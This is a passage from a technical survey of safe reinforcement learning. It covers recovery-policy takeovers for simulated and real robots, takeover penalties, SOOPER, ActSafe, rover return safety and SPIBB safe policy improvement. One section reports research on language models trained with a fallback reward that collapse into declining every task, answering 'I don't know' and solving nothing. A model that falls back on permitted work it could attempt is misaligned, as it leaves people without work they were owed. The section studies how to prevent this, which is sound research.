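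### Copying successful recoveries

If the recovery steps are left out, the learner finds out nothing about how to act in the states where those steps took place. SafeExplorer adds two things to make up for this.

One is a calculated value for each takeover. During training, steps controlled by the recovery policy earn no reward. If the recovery policy needs *k* steps to bring the robot back into the safe region, and everything is deterministic, the value of the state where it took over is

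V(sₜ) = γᵏ V(sₜ₊ₖ).

If the robot falls instead, the value is only the discounted reward of the final step. PPO would otherwise have to estimate these values by trial and error.

SafeExplorer also adds imitation, raising the learner's probability of choosing the recovery policy's actions only when the recovery brought the robot back into the region. Without that condition, the learner would also copy what the recovery policy did just before a fall. The condition is a crude test of an action's quality, since it excludes sensible actions taken when recovery was impossible and includes actions that worked only by luck.

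Daneshmand and colleagues added these parts one at a time. Each cell shows the final reward, then the number of falls during training. Results in the top and bottom rows are averages over ten runs, and the others are averages over five.

| Training method | HalfCheetah | Ant | Go1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counts every step, recorded under the learner's proposed action | 4,884 / 165 | 1,364 / 4,505 | 6,004 / 2,844 |
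| Counts only the learner's steps | 1,982 / 306 | 222 / 50,011 | 4,374 / 972 |
| Adds calculated takeover values | 3,870 / 73 | 174 / 35,481 | 4,473 / 926 |
| Adds copying of successful recoveries | 3,855 / 15 | 2,698 / 866 | 5,509 / 830 |

Correcting the gradient did not help much by itself. It lowered the reward on HalfCheetah, Ant and Go1, and it increased falls on HalfCheetah and Ant but reduced them on Go1. On Ant, nearly all of the improvement came from the copying. In a separate set of ten runs, copying without the calculated values earned a reward of 2,866 with 662 falls, about as good as the full method.

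The correction is essential, though, when the data contain the recovery policy's actual actions. In another experiment, Daneshmand and colleagues kept the calculated values but treated those actions as the learner's own. Training collapsed on all three robots, and Go1 fell more than 117,000 times.

### What the reduction in falls includes

PPO fell 255 times as often as SafeExplorer during training on HalfCheetah, 43 times as often on Ant and 21 times as often on Go1, in ten simulated runs on each. PPO is an easy baseline to beat because it has no fallback and no separate limit on falls. The table also includes two methods that limit expected cost without a recovery policy. One of them, PPO-Lagrangian, adjusts a penalty weight during training.

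| Method | HalfCheetah falls | Ant falls | Go1 falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 3,899 | 37,600 | 17,458 |
| CPO | 17 | 838 | 37,364 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 9 | 3,586 | 12,859 |
| SafeExplorer | 15 | 866 | 830 |

On HalfCheetah, both constrained methods fell about as rarely as SafeExplorer, and on Ant, CPO did too. SafeExplorer earned more reward in both environments, with 3,855 on HalfCheetah against about 2,750 for either constrained method, and 2,698 on Ant against 1,530 for the better one. Go1 was the only environment where SafeExplorer also clearly fell less often than both.

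The counts also leave out the falls that happened while the recovery policies were being trained: 168 for HalfCheetah, 17,723 for Ant and 5,469 for Go1. Counting all of these falls against a single training run shrinks the reductions to factors of 21, 2 and 2.8, respectively. Dividing them among 40 runs that share one recovery policy gives factors of 200, 29 and 18. The larger reductions apply if a recovery controller is already available, but not if it must be trained on the real robot.

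Part of the reduction comes from starting with a small safe region and growing it steadily during training. When Daneshmand and colleagues kept the region at one size, HalfCheetah fell between about 1,400 and 5,000 times, depending on the size. On Go1, a well-chosen fixed region worked about as well as a growing one.

The method can cope with an imperfect recovery policy. On the Ant robot, 8.7% of recoveries ended in a fall, but all ten runs reached the reward that Daneshmand and colleagues had set as success. None of the five competing methods reached it in any run. Copying seems to have kept the learner in states where the recovery policy works. The recovery policy saved the robot in 91.3% of takeovers in one run with copying, compared with 70.4% in one run without it. The robot also left the safe region less than half as often in the run with copying.

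A bad enough recovery policy is worse than none. On Walker2D, a simulated two-legged robot, weak recovery policies led to about three times as many falls as PPO and ruined task learning. A recovery policy's training score did not predict whether it would cause these problems. Daneshmand and colleagues recommend a quick test before any task training, which is to put the robot in states from which it would otherwise fall and count how often the recovery policy saves it.

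### What a takeover should cost the learner

In SAILR, the learner loses 1 point and all its future reward when the base policy takes over. SafeExplorer only discounts the future reward for the steps the recovery takes. With γ = 0.99, a recovery of 5 steps, about the average on HalfCheetah, reduces the value of what follows by 5%. A recovery of 159 steps, the average on Ant, reduces it by 80%.

Which of these penalties is suitable depends on whether the override will stay in place. If it will be removed, takeovers need a large penalty, because a situation that now triggers a takeover may later end in a real accident. If the base policy stays, a large penalty makes the learner avoid states that the base policy could handle well.

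A fixed penalty that is too high or too low can make the robot take the longer route. In the example of the floor and the ledge, the base policy needs 8 steps to cross the ledge, so the correct penalty for a takeover there is 8 points. If the way round takes 15 steps and the penalty is 20, the learner goes round and wastes 7 steps. If the way round takes 5 steps and the penalty is 2, the learner heads for the ledge to be taken over, and the combined policy wastes 3 steps. A fixed penalty also can't be correct for ledges of different lengths, because the base policy needs more steps to cross a longer one.

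Daneshmand and colleagues tested an adapted version of an earlier method for legged robots, which subtracts a fixed penalty from the reward at each takeover step. On Go1, there were 3,651 falls with a penalty of 0.3, 4,573 with a penalty of 1 and 2,314 with a penalty of 3, so the number of falls did not consistently increase or decrease as the penalty grew. On Ant, none of the penalties produced a working policy.

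A more principled value to assign to a takeover in state *s* is the base policy's expected return from that state, V^μ(s). The learner's episode ends at the takeover, with this value as its final reward. On the ledge this is −8, whatever the alternatives are. If the base policy keeps control until the real episode ends, the learner's return equals the combined policy's return on average, so the learner has no incentive to seek or avoid takeovers beyond their real effect. Wendl and colleagues' method, SOOPER, also uses a terminal reward. If the base policy hands control back, the value assigned to the takeover should instead combine the reward the base policy earns while acting with the value of the state in which it returns control. SafeExplorer's calculated value has this form, with the reward during recovery set to zero.

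The value assigned to a takeover has to be estimated, and overestimates are worse than underestimates. If the estimate for the ledge is −3 instead of −8, the learner will seek out the ledge, just as it would if the penalty were too small. Because the learner searches for high scores, it tends to find the states where the estimate is too high. The estimate also covers only reward, so any risk that the base policy fails after a takeover has to be counted separately.

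### When a language model can choose to fall back

The value assigned to a safe fallback can be correct in theory and still fail in training. Arora, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully*, using a single policy that can choose a safe fallback, such as answering "I don't know" or undoing its changes. No second policy takes over, but the designer must likewise choose the fallback's value. Success earns 1, an error earns 0, and the fallback earns *c*, which is between 0 and 1. A policy that maximizes expected reward should attempt a task only if its chance of success is above *c*.

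The simplest test was a maze on a 15 × 15 grid. The policy could try to reach a goal within 50 steps or walk to a safe square that was much easier to reach, and hitting a wall counted as an error. With *c* = 0.1, a policy trained with a standard algorithm called RLOO almost stopped using the safe square and made many errors. With *c* = 0.2, close to the policy's initial success rate, it still solved some mazes but soon stopped improving. At 0.3 and every higher value tested, it soon walked to the safe square every time and solved no mazes.

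The collapse begins because the fallback is the better choice early in training. A policy that solves 20% of mazes earns more by taking a guaranteed reward of 0.3. It would earn even more by learning to solve mazes, but it stops attempting them. Arora and colleagues prove that the training signal then fades, because the gradient of the expected reward shrinks towards zero as the probability of any one outcome approaches 1.

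Suppose a policy has one adjustable number per outcome, and it falls back 99.8% of the time, succeeds 0.1% of the time, and errs 0.1% of the time. With *c* = 0.4, the gradient for making success more likely is only 0.0006. More random exploration did not solve this problem in the maze tests.

Their method, GracefulRL, keeps the same order of preference but maximizes

(1−c) log p(success) + c log(1 − p(error)).

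The logarithm of a probability falls without limit as the probability approaches zero, so the policy incurs a large penalty if its probability of success gets close to zero. With the logarithm, the gradient in the example above is about 0.6, a thousand times larger than before.

The algorithm makes several attempts at each task and gives each attempt a weight:

1. Each success gets (1−c)/(N_S + ε) + c/(N_S + N_F + ε), where N_S and N_F are the numbers of successes and fallbacks, and ε is now a small constant that stops the weights from becoming extreme.
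2. Each fallback gets only c/(N_S + N_F + ε).
3. Each error gets zero.
4. The algorithm subtracts the average weight, then makes attempts with positive results more likely and those with negative results less likely.

With 1 success, 27 fallbacks and 4 errors, *c* = 0.4 and ε = 1, the success gets about 23 times the weight of a fallback, compared with 2.5 times under the plain reward.

The formula implies that this can make a policy less safe. Suppose a policy succeeds in 10% of its attempts at a task and can't improve, and *c* is 0.8. To maximize expected reward, it should always fall back. But the exact logarithmic objective is highest when the policy attempts the task 22% of the time, and so makes an error 20% of the time. With a limited number of attempts per task, the objective encourages attempts less strongly, because many batches contain no success. Even so, an objective that discourages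 giving up is a poor choice for tasks where a single error is unacceptable.

The results are nevertheless much better than those of a fixed reward. Arora and colleagues trained small language models on mathematics problems, and each prompt included an instruction that set the level of caution. On AIME, a hard school mathematics competition, the larger model gave wrong answers 79.1% of the time at the lowest level of caution and 8.9% at the highest. At the highest level, it declined to answer nearly three-quarters of the time, and its success rate was 3.1 percentage points lower than at the lowest level. It solved at most 20.9% of the problems at the lowest level, so this drop was at least about a seventh of its correct answers.

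In Minesweeper, where uncovering a mine ends the game, caution led to more wins and fewer mine hits. A model that earned nothing for stopping safely won 67.4% of games and hit a mine in 17%. With *c* = 0.5, GracefulRL won 77.4% and hit a mine in 6%. Arora and colleagues suggest that learning to avoid mines also led the model to positions that were easier to win from. RLOO with the same fallback reward never won a game or hit a mine.

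They also tried setting the fallback reward during training to a fixed fraction of the policy's current success rate. This keeps the reward low early on, when the policy might otherwise learn to fall back every time, and raises it as the policy improves. In the maze this avoided the collapse, though GracefulRL still achieved more successes with fewer errors. On the mathematics problems, the models stopped falling back instead. The smaller model had practically stopped by step 260 of 1,500. The larger one fell back about 30% of the time at first, then suddenly stopped around step 850 of 1,000, so a check at step 800 would not have revealed the failure. By the end, its answers were wrong about 57% of the time.

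## Widening the range in which the learner may act

A learner collects no data about what follows a blocked action, so a cautious takeover rule can keep it from finding out that the rule is too cautious. The parking car's turn towards the shorter route may be safe, but if the base policy takes over whenever the effect of a turn is uncertain, the car never makes that turn and the effect stays uncertain.

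The learner can widen its range by using data from permitted actions to learn about blocked ones. If the car may turn by up to 10 degrees, data from 10-degree turns may make the prediction for 12 degrees precise enough to permit those turns too, and the process can then repeat. PI-SRL's known region grew in a similar way, but PI-SRL did not estimate how much harm an action might do.

### Exploring for reward and exploring for safety

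Most exploration methods are designed to find reward. A common one, optimism, treats an untested action as if it had the highest return consistent with the data. Trying the action either shows that it is good or provides data that correct the estimate.

With a safety limit, the most promising action may be blocked, and the permitted action that would reveal most about it may earn no reward. In an early version of *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, Moldovan and Abbeel give the example of a self-driving car that needs to test its brakes in rain or snow, but only where that is safe. The test doesn't get the car to its destination any sooner, but it shows how much distance the car needs to stop, and therefore how fast it can safely go.

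*ActSafe* (As, Sukhija and colleagues, 2024) puts this kind of exploration into a separate phase. For a fixed number of episodes, the learner ignores the task and is rewarded for visiting states where its model of the world is uncertain. It may use only policies whose expected cost stays within the budget under every model that fits the data. As data accumulate, fewer models fit, so the worst case improves and more policies qualify. The learner then switches to the task's own reward.

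In simulated pendulum and cart-and-pole tasks, ActSafe had no safety violations during ten episodes of exploration. A version that used only the average prediction was unsafe, though it ended with a higher reward. In three navigation tasks where the robot got no reward for approaching the goal, ActSafe did much better than a learner that pursued the reward from the start, and it exceeded the safety limit only once. But in these camera-based tasks, each learner first collected data for 200,000 steps during which safety violations weren't counted, and on a real machine someone would have to collect that data safely.

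A proof for the idealised version of ActSafe shows that, with high probability, every episode is safe and the final policy is close to the best one within reach. The number of exploration episodes in the proof grows at least with the sixth power of the episode's length, so doubling the length requires at least 64 times as many. Wendl and colleagues object that performance can be arbitrarily poor throughout exploration, which matters if the machine is meant to work while it learns.

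### SOOPER's test

Their own method, SOOPER, has no separate phase and keeps the base policy available. It starts with a model made of several neural networks, each of which predicts the result of an action. As in Xue and colleagues' method, disagreement between the networks is a sign of too little data. SOOPER measures uncertainty by the spread of the predictions after *n* episodes, σₙ(s,a).

SOOPER then estimates how much cost the base policy would incur if it took over after the learner's next action. Ideally, this would be the highest expected cost under any model that fits the data, but that is too hard to compute. Wendl and colleagues instead use the average prediction and add a penalty for uncertainty at every step:

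Q(s,a) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ ( c(sₜ,aₜ) + λ‖σₙ(sₜ,aₜ)‖ ) ].

The first action is *a*, and the base policy chooses every later action. λ is now the penalty per unit of uncertainty. If λ is large enough and the real system lies within the model's range of uncertainty, Q is at least as high as the true expected cost.

At step *t*, the learner acts if

cost so far + γᵗ Q(sₜ,aₜ) < d,

and otherwise the base policy does. Here is an invented example with a budget of 10 and no discounting:

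| Situation | Cost so far | Predicted cost | Uncertainty penalty | Total | Who acts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty ignored | 6 | 3 | 0 | 9 | Learner |
| Little data | 6 | 3 | 2 | 11 | Base policy |
| More data | 6 | 3 | 0.5 | 9.5 | Learner |
| More data, costlier start | 7 | 3 | 0.5 | 10.5 | Base policy |

The penalty of 2 could come from 40 remaining steps at 0.05 each. Most of it would then come from the base policy's later steps, so the test can block an action even when its immediate effect is well known. Data from anywhere along the base policy's path help reduce the penalty. The last row shows that the same action in the same state can be allowed in one episode and blocked in another, depending on how much budget is left.

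In the safety proof, once the base policy takes over, it keeps control until the end of the episode. This rules out crashes caused by alternating between two safe policies, as happened when the robot hit the post.

### Imagined episodes

The learner trains mostly inside the model, and real episodes supply data to improve the model. SOOPER also applies its test in the imagined episodes. If the base policy takes over, the imagined episode ends, and the final reward is the lowest return the base policy could earn from that state, given the data.

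Suppose the learner has earned 20 points when the base policy takes over, and the base policy would earn between 35 and 45 more. The imagined episode is scored at 55, using the low end of that range. The learner will therefore prefer a route worth 58 that needs no takeover, even if the base policy would really have earned 40, for a total of 60. These mistakes shrink as the data narrow the range. Wendl and colleagues prove that, with this low estimate, the combined policy earns at least as much as the learner's training score, apart from errors in predicting how the system moves.

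Removing these endings left the learner with no signal that it was causing takeovers, and costs stayed high in the cart-and-pole and race car simulations. When the endings were kept, the base policy had to take over less often as training went on.

The imagined reward also includes a bonus for uncertainty:

r(s,a) + (λ_explore + λ_expand) × ‖σₙ(s,a)‖.

Both parts of the bonus reward uncertainty, one to encourage the search for reward and the other to encourage the search for safe actions. Uncertainty therefore makes a state more attractive in training, but also makes a takeover there more likely. This combines optimism about reward with pessimism about cost, and draws the learner to the least familiar states that the test still permits. In the cart-and-pole task, the learner explored too little to widen its range when the bonus was small, and spent too much time exploring when it was large.

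### What SOOPER's guarantees assume

Wendl and colleagues' safety proof assumes that the system changes smoothly, with random noise of a known kind, and that the base policy is safe from the starting states under every model that fits the initial knowledge. It also assumes that the model is calibrated, meaning that the system's true behaviour lies within the model's range of uncertainty for every state and action in every episode. If the model is overconfident, the penalty is too small and the test lets through actions that it should block. Agreement among the networks does not establish calibration, because they can all make the same mistake.

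A second theorem concerns regret, which is the return lost compared with the best safe policy, added up over all N training episodes. The regret grows no faster than

Γ^(7/2) × √N,

apart from constants, where Γ measures how much the data can still teach the model. If Γ stayed constant, 100 times as many episodes would bring only 10 times the total loss, and the average loss per episode would fall to a tenth. But Γ usually grows with the number of episodes. The theorem promises a falling average only if Γ grows more slowly than roughly the seventh root of N.

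This theorem also needs a much stronger condition on the base policy. The base policy's expected future cost must be no higher than the best safe policy's in every state, including states the base policy would never visit by itself. A base policy that can only brake fails this condition if the best safe policy can swerve round the lorry from 35 m away. SOOPER then converges to the best policy among those from which the base policy can always take over safely. The safety guarantee does not depend on this condition.

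The regret proof also requires the base policy to vary its actions at random, because those variations link the base policy's data to the actions that the test blocks. If the variations are small, the link is extremely weak. For a single action between −1 and 1, with random variation of standard deviation 0.2, one constant in the bound is greater than 10²¹. The theorem therefore shows that the learner will eventually approach the best policy but gives no useful estimate of how long that will take.

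### SOOPER in simulation and on a race car

Wendl and colleagues tested SOOPER on five simulated tasks, including walking and driving. They had trained the base policies in simulators that differed from the test environment, for example in the strength of the motors. They compared SOOPER with SAILR and two constrained methods, all starting from the same base policies. Averaged over 128 runs, SOOPER's cost stayed within the budget throughout training on every task, though individual runs may have exceeded it. Its reward was about equal to or higher than that of any other method that stayed within the budget.

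Another experiment tested how much it helps to have a base policy that can do the task rather than only stop the robot. The robot had to reach a target half as wide as the one the base policy had trained on. SOOPER with this base policy learned fastest. With a fallback controller that only braked, the robot stayed within the budget but learned more slowly, even though the learner started from the same trained policy. Learners that started from scratch did not master the task within 200 episodes with either fallback.

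The real-world test used a remote-controlled race car that received 60 commands a second and had to reach a goal behind three tyres. Its base policy came from a physics simulator. Over five training runs, SOOPER ended with about twice the base policy's reward, and the average cost stayed within the limit throughout. In a second experiment, the base policy came solely from about ten minutes of recorded driving, and SOOPER again improved on it within the limit. Few other experiments show so directly that a learner can outperform a working base policy on a real machine while that policy remains available to take over.

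The car could touch a tyre and still stay within the limit. Each collision counted toward the limit as the car's kinetic energy, which grows with the square of its speed, so a touch at 0.5 m/s counted a sixteenth as much as one at 2 m/s. This measure is reasonable for a toy car among tyres, but near people or fragile equipment it would have to reflect the harm that even a light touch can do.

### Checking several models

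*Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Vignola, Lee and colleagues, 2026) replaces SOOPER's penalty with a set of sampled models. Before each episode, the method searches for the policy with the highest predicted reward among those whose expected cost is within the limit in every model. Suppose the limit is 10 and five models predict costs of 7, 8, 8, 9 and 12 for a policy. The average is 8.8, but the method rejects the policy because of the fifth model. If new data bring that model's prediction below 10, the policy becomes available.

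The chosen policy then runs for the whole episode, without a base policy as backup. The method needs a safe policy only so that it has one to choose at the start. It can therefore use policies that pass through states the base policy could not handle, but nothing corrects the chosen policy if all the models are wrong.

The safety proof requires enough samples for at least one to be close to the real system. With *k* state variables and an allowed failure probability δ, the number is

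M ≥ log δ / log(1 − exp(−k(B²/2 + φ))).

B limits how far the real system may differ from the initial model, and φ grows as the required closeness gets stricter. For k = 4, φ = 1 and δ = 0.05, the formula gives about 1,200 samples if B = 1 and about 490,000 if B = 2. Vignola and colleagues found that 30 samples were enough in practice for their small simulations and five neural networks for larger tasks, but the proof does not cover the neural-network version.

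They also replace the exploration bonus with a minimum on the total uncertainty each policy is expected to pass through. If the policy with the highest reward already meets the minimum, the learner uses it. Otherwise, the learner has to choose a more informative policy. Exploration ends when no safe policy can reach the minimum, so setting it too high stops exploration early instead of encouraging more of it. In the pendulum task, this method found a good policy sooner than ActSafe did with three or five episodes of pure exploration.

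In larger simulations, Vignola and colleagues compared their method with SOOPER, starting both from the same recorded data. Over 25 runs per task, their method stayed within the budget in every episode and earned more reward than the safe methods in the comparison. They also trained a real race car for 75 episodes in each of three runs. The car improved on its initial policy and stayed within a budget chosen to allow minor contacts with the tyres. A version that checked only the average prediction incurred higher costs.

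The method guarantees a near-optimal result only among policies that can be reached by gradual changes, with every policy along the way safe. This could exclude the parking car's shorter route. Gradually bending the long route into the short one may at some point send the car into the obstacle, even though both routes are safe.

### When nobody can reset the system

ActSafe, SOOPER and the sampling method all learn in episodes, and the system returns to a starting state after each one. A person can carry the race car back, but nobody can do that for a rover on Mars. If the rover drives down a slope that it can't climb again, its exploration is over, even if it is undamaged.

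Moldovan and Abbeel (2012), in the full version of *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, define safety as the ability to return. A rover's exploration policy is safe at level δ if some return policy would bring the rover home with probability at least δ after a recall at a random time. The method needs no existing base policy, because it computes the return policy from the available knowledge of the terrain.

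A single return policy has to work across the possible maps. Suppose the rover can enter a valley that has one exit, either on the left or on the right, and a wrong turn would trap it. An exit certainly exists, but the rover has only an even chance of choosing it. If the safety rule required only that each possible map have an exit, the valley would wrongly count as safe. Averaging the maps can be misleading too. In the Mars simulation described below, a rule based on average predictions did as badly as having no safety rule.

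Deciding whether any policy meets the condition is NP-hard, so no known algorithm can do it efficiently in every case. Moldovan and Abbeel use a stricter condition that is easier to check. It still guarantees the required chance of return, but it rules out some safe moves. In one of their examples, it doubled the estimated risk of failure.

The range of permitted moves can grow without the rover taking any risk. In a simple grid world, the rover at first avoided one step because it had not found a way back. It then observed the terrain from other squares, found a return path, and took the step.

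For the Mars test, Moldovan and Abbeel used height data for an area of 2 km by 1 km. The simulated rover could go down slopes of up to 45 degrees but climb slopes of only up to 5 degrees. They measured how much it learned about the terrain in 15,000 steps by how much the uncertainty (entropy) of its height map fell.

| Required chance of return | Reduction in uncertainty |
|---|---|
| 98% | 7,680 |
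| 90% | 12,660 |
| 70% | 35,975 |
| No requirement | 3,214 |

The unrestricted rover soon got stuck in a crater, so even the rover on the most cautious setting learned more than twice as much. Among the cautious settings, the rover learned more when it was allowed more risk, but few operators would accept a 30% chance of losing it. These figures come from a single simulated area, and the size of the benefit depends on how many traps the terrain contains.

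A learner that is able to return may still face danger on the way back. *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (2016) requires both safe steps and a safe return path, and tests this on a smaller part of the same Martian region. The rover explored over 80% of the area it could safely reach. Without the return requirement, it soon reached a place with no safe path to its next target.

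## Promising results no worse than the base policy's

Moldovan and Abbeel call a rover's exploration safe if the rover can probably get home. Researchers who improve policies from recorded data often use the word differently. They call a new policy π safe if, with high probability, its average return is no lower than the base policy's, apart from a tolerated loss ζ:

P( J(π) ≥ J(μ) − ζ ) ≥ 1 − δ.

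Here δ is the chance that the promise fails because the data were misleading. Neither ζ nor δ limits how badly a single run can go.

Suppose the base policy earns 100 points in every run. A new policy earns 106 points in 999 runs out of 1,000, and in the other run it wrecks the machine and loses 900. Its average is about 105, so it counts as safe. With a large enough penalty for the wreck, it would not, but someone has to know that the wreck can happen to set that penalty. Galesloot, Rhemrev and Jansen (2026) similarly object in *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* that the promise compares the new policy with one that people assume to be safe, and doesn't establish how safe the new one is.

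The promise is still useful where a bad run costs only money or time.

### SPIBB step by step

Safe policy improvement trains a new policy on a fixed set of records, usually collected by running the base policy, without trying out the new policy during training. This suits tasks such as crop management, where the result of a decision may take years to appear.

The obvious method is to estimate from the records how likely each action is to lead to each next state, and then compute the best policy for that model. This often goes wrong because the base policy takes some actions very rarely. If an action appears in the records only once and happened to go well, the model predicts that it always will.

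Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes (2017), in *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping*, allow changes only where there is enough data. Their method, SPIBB, works as follows:

1. Count how often each pair of state and action appears in the records.
2. Wherever the count is below a threshold N, keep the base policy's probability for that action.
3. In each state, add up the base policy's probabilities for the remaining actions, and give the whole sum to the one with the highest estimated return.
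4. Estimate the returns again under the new policy, and repeat step 3 until nothing changes.

Here is an invented example with two states and a threshold of 20. The estimated returns are those of the last round.

| State | Action | Base policy | Times seen | Estimated return | SPIBB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hall | left | 60% | 60 | 4 | 0% |
| Hall | right | 30% | 30 | 6 | 90% |
| Hall | straight on | 10% | 10 | 9 | 10% |
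| Storeroom | left | 60% | 12 | 3 | 60% |
| Storeroom | right | 30% | 6 | 5 | 30% |
| Storeroom | straight on | 10% | 2 | 8 | 10% |

The obvious method would go straight on in both rooms, based on ten observations in one and two in the other. SPIBB leaves the policy unchanged in the storeroom. In the hall, it moves the 60% probability from left to right, which raises the estimated return from 5.1 to 6.3.

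SPIBB would still go straight 10% of the time even if it estimated that action's value to be very low. Laroche and colleagues also tried a variant that can lower the probability of a rarely seen action but never raise it. This variant did better than SPIBB in most of their experiments, though it has no proof of safety. *Safe Policy Improvement with Soft Baseline Bootstrapping* (2019) replaces the sharp threshold with a limit on the total change to the policy in each state, counting changes to poorly known actions more heavily.

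A count measures how much data the records contain about an action, not how dangerous the action is. If the records happen to include none of an action's rare crashes, SPIBB can choose that action every time.

### What the bound allows

Laroche and colleagues prove that SPIBB keeps the promise with a tolerated loss of

ζ = 4V_max/(1−γ) × √( (2/N) × log(2|S||A|2^|S|/δ) ) − G.

V_max is the largest possible return, and |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions. G is the estimated model's predicted gain over the base policy. Raising the threshold N shrinks the first term but leaves fewer places where the policy can change.

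In practice the first term is very large. For a grid of 25 squares with four actions, where the return is always between 0 and 1, the term is about 181 when γ = 0.95, δ = 0.05 and the threshold is N = 10. The theorem therefore allows a loss far larger than any that could occur. Reducing the term to 0.1 would take about 33 million observations of each state-action pair. Laroche and colleagues therefore choose N by experiment, and the main evidence for SPIBB is its measured performance.

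Wienhöft, Suilen and colleagues (2023) later tightened the bound in *More for Less*. The original bound includes the factor 2^|S| because an action might lead to any state. They instead treat each outcome as a chain of two-way choices, first between one state and all the others, then between a second state and those remaining, and so on. The required count then grows with the logarithm of the number of states instead of in proportion to it. The chain appears only in the proof, so the algorithm stays the same. For 100 states, four actions, 90% confidence and a tolerated loss of 0.1, the original formula requires about 100 million observations per state-action pair and the new one about 21 million. Their tightest version still requires more than 10 million, which they call infeasible.

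Knowledge about the task can reduce the amount of data needed. On a slippery floor, for example, the chance of slipping may be the same on every square, so a slip on one square is evidence about all of them. Engelen, Pérez and Suilen (2025), in *Data-Efficient Safe Policy Improvement Using Parametric Structure*, pool the counts of state-action pairs that share the same unknown probabilities. They also discard actions that the best policy would never take, whatever those probabilities are. In some of their tests, each technique cut the data needed by about a factor of 100. But an error in a pooled estimate affects every pair that shares it, and in the worst runs the policy fell further below the base policy than ordinary SPIBB's did. A higher threshold reduced this problem. In a taxi task, the guarantee still allowed a loss of about 2,895 points, far more than any they observed.

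### How SPIBB performs

In Laroche and colleagues' main experiment, an agent crosses a 5 × 5 grid from one corner to the opposite corner. It moves in its chosen direction 75% of the time and otherwise slips sideways or backwards. The base policy scores 0.4 and the best possible policy 0.6. Laroche and colleagues generated a set of records, trained a policy on it with each method, and measured each policy's average return. They repeated this 100,000 times and looked at the worst 1% of the trained policies as well as the mean.

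The obvious method beat the base policy on average, but fairly often it produced a disastrous policy, sometimes even from very large sets of records. A more pessimistic method, which maximises the return under the worst model that fits the data, did even worse. Its policy stayed in the middle of the grid, where the records were densest, instead of heading for the goal. The SPIBB variant outperformed the base policy even in its worst 1%. SPIBB itself did slightly worse than the variant, and fell below the base policy only with a low threshold and just ten recorded trips.

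These worst cases are policies that perform poorly on average, not single runs that went badly. A policy with a high average and a rare disaster would score well on both measures.

On randomly generated problems with a poor base policy, the obvious method did better than SPIBB when data were scarce, because almost any change was an improvement. When the base policy was close to the best possible, only the SPIBB methods avoided large losses in the worst 1% of runs.

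Laroche and colleagues also trained a neural network to steer a simulated helicopter. Exact counts are useless because no state recurs, so they counted nearby states too, giving closer ones more weight. Ordinary training on the same records made the helicopter fly worse than the base policy. With a threshold of 1 or more, SPIBB improved mean performance, and with 8 or more it also improved the worst 10%. The proof does not cover these approximate counts, which depend on a good measure of distance, as PI-SRL does.

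### When nobody wrote the base policy down

If the records come from doctors or call-centre staff, there may be no base policy to copy. *Safe Policy Improvement with an Estimated Baseline Policy* (Simão, Laroche and Tachet des Combes, 2020) estimates one from the records. If the staff chose an action in 30 of the 100 recorded visits to a state, the estimated policy chooses it 30% of the time.

The tolerated loss then grows by

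2R_max/(1−γ) × √( (3|S||A| + 4 log(1/δ′)) / (2n) ),

where R_max is the largest reward for one step and *n* is the number of recorded episodes. The chance of failure grows by 2δ′. For the 25-square grid, 10,000 episodes and δ′ = 0.01, the extra loss is about 5, again more than the whole range of returns. In experiments, though, SPIBB lost little by using the estimate instead of the true base policy.

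However, the estimated policy picks an action at random in any state missing from the records, and those are the states where a fallback matters most.

### Adding a limit on danger

Galesloot and colleagues combine SPIBB with a shield computed from the same records. The designer specifies which states are unsafe, which are the goal, and which moves are possible. For each possible move, the method computes a range that very probably contains the move's true probability. The range extends about √(log(2/δ′)/(2N)) on either side of the estimate, where N is now the number of observations and δ′ is the chance of error for that move. With 100 observations and δ′ = 0.001, the range extends about 0.19 each way.

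The method then assumes the worst probabilities within these ranges and calculates each action's chance of reaching the goal without entering an unsafe state. It forbids an action if the chance of failure is θ or more, even when the safest actions follow it. It also removes the forbidden actions from the base policy, and SPIBB improves the policy using only the permitted ones.

In four simulated tasks, each repeated 1,000 times, the shield helped most when data were scarce. In the largest task, a Pacman maze with 118,000 states, the worst 1% of policies trained with the shield did better than the average policy trained without it, at every amount of data. However, the base policies in these tests acted at random at least half the time, so the shield had many obvious mistakes to remove, and it would have fewer with a trusted base policy.

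The shield also limits risk less than it appears to, because it applies the limit to each action separately, without counting risks already taken. With θ = 0.2, the setting in three of the four tasks, a policy could take three actions in a row that each carry nearly a 20% risk of disaster, as long as there is a safe way to continue after each one. The total risk would be close to 49%. When no action meets the limit, the method permits those that come closest, so the guarantee does not apply there.

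### Comparing both policies under the same model

SPIBB simplifies an earlier and more ambitious idea. Petrik, Chow and Ghavamzadeh (2016), in *Safe Policy Improvement by Minimizing Robust Baseline Regret*, look for the policy with the largest guaranteed gain:

max over π of min over M of [ J_M(π) − J_M(μ) ].

M is any model that fits the data, and J_M is the expected return if that model is right. The base policy's gain over itself is zero, so the best policy's guaranteed gain is never negative. The resulting policy takes new actions in states where the model is accurate or the improvement is large, and follows the base policy elsewhere.

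An example from their paper has two possible models:

| Policy | Return under model 1 | Return under model 2 | Guaranteed gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Action A | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Action B | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| A or B with equal chance | 2.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 |

Only the random mixture is sure to be an improvement. A more common test would reject it because the mixture's worst return, 1.5, is lower than the base policy's best, 2. But these returns come from different models, only one of which can be right. Even the base policy would fail this test against itself, because its worst return is lower than its best.

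The fairer comparison is harder to compute. To find a policy's worst possible return, a computer can usually choose the worst probabilities one state at a time. Here it must find a single model under which the new policy does as badly as possible relative to the base policy. Where both policies take the same action, changing its probabilities alters both returns, and the worst change depends on the probabilities chosen in all the other states. Petrik and colleagues prove that finding this model is NP-hard even when the new policy is fixed.

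The difficulty disappears if the effects of the base policy's actions are known exactly, because its return is then a fixed number. Petrik and colleagues' practical algorithm assumes this, which is reasonable when the records come from the base policy and it always takes the same action in a given state. Laroche and colleagues object that if the base policy sometimes tries every action, this assumption would treat the effects of all actions as known exactly, and the method would reduce to the obvious one.

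### Testing a whole policy on old records

High-confidence policy improvement accepts or rejects a candidate policy as a whole. It estimates the candidate's return by importance weighting, computes a lower limit on that estimate, and keeps the base policy unless the limit is high enough. It needs no model and works with infinitely many states.

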